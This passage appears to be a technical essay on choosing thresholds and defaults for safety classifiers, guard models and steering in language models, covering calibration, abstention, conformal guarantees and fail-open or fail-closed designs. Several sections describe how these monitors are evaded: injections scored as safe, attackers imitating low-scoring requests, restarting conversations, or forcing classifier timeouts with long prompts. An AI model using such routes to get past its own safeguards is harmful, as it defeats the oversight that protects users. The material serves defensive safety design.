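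The formula assumes that the safeguard always works. If it prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 2%. A milder safeguard may also burden harmless users less. If a fallback prevents half the harm and imposes a fifth of the burden of a refusal, its threshold should be 0.4%. A developer who replaces refusals with a fallback should therefore also reset the threshold.

### When the score is not a probability

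The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the requests with a score of 1% are harmful. Suppose a selector gives 10,000 requests a score of 0.1%, but 3% of them are harmful. If a false activation counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, the rule lets all the requests through, for a total loss of 29,700. Intervening on all of them would have led to a loss of 9,700.

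Balanced training data cause the opposite error. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests produces probabilities calibrated for traffic in which half of all requests are harmful. If the real share is one in 1,000, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, and the score has to reach about 91% before the probability is 1%. Correcting for this helps, but *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that the share of harmful cases explained only part of the shift in thresholds between datasets. On Japanese prompts, the classifier's ranking reversed, which no choice of threshold can correct.

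Accurate guard models can still be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tended to be overconfident and were significantly miscalibrated under attack. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The larger of two Prompt-Guard detectors missed 69% of injections meant to hijack the model's behaviour, and the smaller missed 97%. A measure of their confidence when they missed an attack was between 0.996 and 0.999 for both. If this is the average probability they gave to the text being safe, they scored the missed attacks at 0.4% or less on average, and even a 1%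 threshold would let most of them through.

Developers have little room to adjust a threshold when nearly all of a guard's scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. By contrast, a guard that produced only a label had an average calibration error of 4.3%, and rescaling its scores with a single constant reduced this to 1.5%.

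### Abstaining when unsure

A selector can also decline to decide. In 1970, Chow published a rule for when a classifier should do this. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it out for two classes, where a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{intervene} & p > 1 - c \\ \text{abstain} & c \le p \le 1 - c \\ \text{pass} & p < c \end{cases}$$

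With $c = 0.2$, the classifier decides only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%. The two-threshold cascade for Gemini has the same structure.

Safety decisions rarely have equal costs. If abstaining costs $C$ and always leads to the right decision, it is the best choice when

$$\frac{C}{L_{\text{miss}}} < p < 1 - \frac{C}{L_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a false activation, 99 to a miss, and 0.2 to a second check. The selector should then trigger a second check whenever $p$ is between 0.2% and 80%.

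The upper limit depends heavily on the quality of the second check. If the check misses one harmful request in ten, the range shrinks to between about 0.2% and 7%. Above 7%, it is better to apply the safeguard immediately, because the harm from requests the second check would miss outweighs the false activations it would prevent.

Abstaining can mean sending the request to a person or a stronger model, asking the user what they are trying to do, or applying a mild safeguard. Asking the user can resolve an honest ambiguity, but an attacker can lie. A mild safeguard is more useful against attackers because it doesn't depend on the user's answer.

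Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Poor calibration can make abstention look better than it is. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard trained without a calibration step scored well on the cases it decided itself, but only because it deferred many more cases.

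### Steering only when it is likely to help

Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA) applies a similar idea to activation steering. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) presented it in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* at ICML, a machine learning conference. They train a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict the model's error from its hidden state $h$, and then look for the smallest change $v$ that brings the predicted error down to a threshold $\alpha$:

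$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & w^\top h \le \alpha \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha - w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w & w^\top h > \alpha \end{cases}$$

The threshold therefore controls both when the system steers and how strongly. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the system steers three times as strongly at a predicted error of 0.7 as at 0.5, and does not steer at 0.3.

To choose $\alpha$, the researchers try ten values on $N$ labelled examples that the probe has not seen. They accept a value only if it improves accuracy by more than

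$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $K = 10$ is the number of values tried and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 examples, the improvement has to exceed 6.2 percentage points. If no value qualifies, MERA leaves the model alone on that task.

The main results cover 60 combinations of model, task and scoring method. MERA raised accuracy in 24 of them, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. Steering at a fixed strength with another kind of probe reduced accuracy to zero in six. MERA's cautious approach missed some possible gains but avoided nearly all losses in accuracy.

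These were classification tasks on models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA doesn't directly address open-ended text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues adapted MERA to reduce toxic output. Their version consistently improved on the steering method they combined it with, but DSAS mostly did better.

Doing nothing when unsure is a safe default only if the unprotected model is safe. It was sensible in MERA's tests because the worst result was the accuracy the model already had. But Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt in Kassem and colleagues' router tests, so a gate that did nothing when unsure would let that model's harmful answers through.

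### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can set a threshold without trusting the scores as probabilities. Suppose a selector scores 999 harmful requests, and the developer sets it to flag every new request that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest. A new harmful request from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The selector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the miss rate is 1%. With $n$ calibration cases and a threshold at the $k$-th lowest score,

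$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

if there are no ties. Statisticians call this conformal calibration. It is distribution-free, which means that it works for any pattern of scores, however badly calibrated. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have swapped places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities.

The 1% is an average over many possible calibration sets. With any one set of 999, the true miss rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, the developer would have to use the fifth-lowest score, which flags more harmless requests. The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless requests are flagged. If the selector scores ten of the harmful cases as completely ordinary, the threshold will be so low that nearly everything is flagged.

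The missed 1% can also be concentrated in one group. If people in distress make up 1% of the cases needing protection, the selector could miss all of them and still meet its target. Setting a separate threshold for each type of case, each with a 1% target, solves this but needs at least 99 calibration cases of each type.

### Guarantees for routers

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) applies the approach to model choice. An accurate but opaque model is available for every input, and a small gate selects in advance which inputs go to a simpler model instead. An input is unsafe to route if the simpler model's error would exceed the opaque model's by more than a set tolerance. With probability $1-\delta$, the method guarantees that at most a share $\alpha$ of the routed inputs are unsafe.

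To choose the gate's threshold, the researchers count the unsafe cases among the calibration inputs that the gate would route, then calculate an upper confidence limit on the true share of routed inputs that are unsafe. With no unsafe cases among 300 routed inputs and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.76%. If no threshold keeps the limit below $\alpha$, the gate routes nothing.

Whether any threshold can work depends on the share $\pi$ of inputs that are safe to route. The gate must let through safe inputs at a much higher rate than unsafe ones:

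$$\frac{\text{share of safe inputs routed}}{\text{share of unsafe inputs routed}} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi \alpha}$$

With 16% of inputs safe and $\alpha = 0.2$, the ratio must be at least 21. The table shows results averaged over 35 datasets at that $\alpha$.

| Extra error allowed | Inputs safe to route | Inputs routed | Routed inputs that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (simpler model must be better) | 16% | 0% | none routed |
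| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 74% | 45% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 66% | 12% |

The average stayed below the 20% limit, but individual results sometimes exceeded it. The unsafe share was too high in 12% of the combinations of dataset and tolerance in which the gate routed anything, compared with 74% for a gate that simply used a score cutoff of 0.5. When the researchers tightened the limit to 10%, their method's failure rate rose to 21%, about twice the 10% that $\delta$ seems to allow. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration cases behind strict thresholds. These rates also exclude every combination in which the gate routed nothing and so could not fail.

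The paper's search procedure may be another cause. It tries thresholds from the most permissive to the strictest and keeps the first that passes, so there are many chances for a threshold to pass by luck. The standard method for testing a sequence without a correction for multiple tests starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. The stated guarantee therefore looks less secure than the paper's proof suggests.

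The experiments used tables of numbers, not requests to language models. A similar gate could decide which requests may go to a cheaper, less protected model, provided the developer had reliable labels for how much harm each model would do.

### Limiting disturbance to safe answers

A guarantee can protect harmless users instead. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use a probe that estimates, after each possible next token, the probability $V_t$ that the finished answer will be safe. The system samples only tokens for which $V_t$ is at least $c$. If the estimates were perfect, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbed would be at most

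$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \operatorname{mean}\!\left[\frac{1-p(X)}{p(X)}\right]$$

where $p(X)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $X$ safely without help, and the mean is over cases with safe answers. If the model answers every prompt safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.3 at most 4.8%.

The bound holds because, among answers that end up safe, the odds of turning out unsafe behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10. Similarly, a safe answer's odds of turning out unsafe are unlikely ever to rise far above their starting value.

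Real estimates contain errors, so the researchers calibrate the threshold $c$ on answers known to be safe. They record the probe's lowest value in each answer and choose $c$ so that the filter disturbs, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of new safe answers. The next table shows what share of all answers a language model judged safe on two collections of prompts.

| Safe answers the filter may disturb | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
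|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 65% | 96% | 92.5% |

The 5% limit brought no measurable gain in safety, given standard errors of one to three points. Safety clearly improved only when the filter was allowed to disturb a quarter to nearly half of the safe answers. A disturbed answer may still be good, but Einbinder and colleagues give examples where the filter turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. The same language model judged the results and labelled the probe's training data, so the probe may partly have learned that model's preferences.

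The filter also needs a default for when all 40 tokens it samples fall below the threshold. In that case, it falls back to the token with the highest value. This lets generation continue, but it also lets through a token that the filter was supposed to exclude. On HH-RLHF, the fallback rate was 68% at the most aggressive setting and under 10% at milder settings.

### Decisions that last for a conversation

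Errors accumulate when a selector judges each message separately. If errors are independent, a selector that wrongly fires on 1% of harmless messages will do so at least once in about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. If it catches 90% of harmful messages, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) calibrate a threshold on whole conversations. Their system updates a score after every turn and ends the conversation if the score falls to the threshold or below. The calibration data are malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the attack succeeds. If there are 999 such conversations and the goal is to stop 95% of attacks, the threshold has to be high enough for the system to end at least 950 of the conversations before the user sees an unsafe answer. Only the conversations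 have to be exchangeable, so the messages within a conversation can depend on one another.

Ending the conversation stops an attacker from rephrasing the last message, but one false activation ends a harmless conversation. A gentler design could keep a safeguard on until several messages in a row score well below the threshold. Neither design prevents an attacker from starting a new conversation. If each new conversation has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent conversations. Stopping repeated attempts requires keeping a record across the whole account, which puts heavy users at greater risk of false activations.

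### When the guarantees lapse

All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on carefully written prompts, which is why the thresholds flagged too many prompts from real users. If developers know how the inputs have changed, they can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but Uddin and colleagues note that estimating the weights adds uncertainty.

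An attacker breaks the assumption deliberately, such as by writing every request to resemble the nine of 999 requests that scored below the threshold in the example. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly selected red teams to produce the calibration data. The resulting guarantee covers attackers who are drawn from the same pool and use the same kinds of methods, but not someone who studies the selector after release.

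### Failing open, failing closed or keeping some protection

A system that fails open applies no safeguard when the selector is unsure or unavailable, while one that fails closed applies the safeguard unless the selector clears the request. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an idea of the possible drawbacks of each default. It reports experiments that strengthened one internal feature linked to refusal, either on every prompt or only when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe.

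| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always on | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Conditional | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

With this safeguard, failing closed would make the model almost useless, while failing open would leave about 42% of harmful prompts without a refusal. If every harmful prompt without a refusal counts as harm, then $h_0 = 0.417$, $h_1 = 0.040$ and the conditional system's $R = 0.141$. Solving the harm formula for recall gives $r \approx 73\%$, assuming the prompts the classifier missed were typical. Missed prompts account for about 11 of the 14 percentage points of remaining harm.

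The developer could reduce those 11 points by improving the selector or by making the unprotected model safer. Halving the selector's misses reduces overall harm by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)(h_0 - h_1)$, while halving $h_0$ reduces it by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)h_0$. Halving $h_0$ is therefore always at least as good. Here, the two changes would lower $R$ to 9.0% and 8.5%. In percentage points, lowering $h_0$ by one point helps more than raising recall by one point when

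$$1 - r > h_0 - h_1$$

This happens when recall is poor or the conditional safeguard adds little. It also happens when an attacker has found a blind spot, because $r$ is then close to zero for that attacker and $R$ is close to $h_0$.

That is the main argument for keeping a weak safeguard always on, such as light safety training or the shared-expert training in SEAL, and adding a stronger one when the selector fires. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the selector catches 90% of them, and the strong safeguard stops 99% of those it receives. Suppose a weak safeguard stops 60% of the harmful requests that the selector misses and spoils one harmless answer in 1,000.

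| Default | Harm, selector working | Harm, selector down | Harmless requests affected, working | Harmless requests affected, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 109 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 109 | 10 | 9,990 | 999,000 |
| Weak safeguard always on | 49 | 400 | about 11,000 | 999 |

The rule for setting the threshold can also guide whether to fail open or closed during an outage. Without a score, the best estimate of $p$ is the overall share of harmful requests, which is 0.1% here. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false activation, the threshold is 1%, so failing open is better than applying the strong safeguard to everyone. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, the threshold is about 0.01% and the system should fail closed.

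The overall share stops being a good estimate once attackers learn of the outage, or if they can cause one, for example by sending a prompt so long that the classifier runs out of time. A failure on one unusual request is therefore more suspicious than a failure that affects all traffic, and the system should treat the two differently. The default should also depend on the type of request. An AI agent can usually wait for the selector to recover before it deletes files or sends money, but a person in distress needs an answer immediately, so a better default there is to add crisis contacts to the reply.
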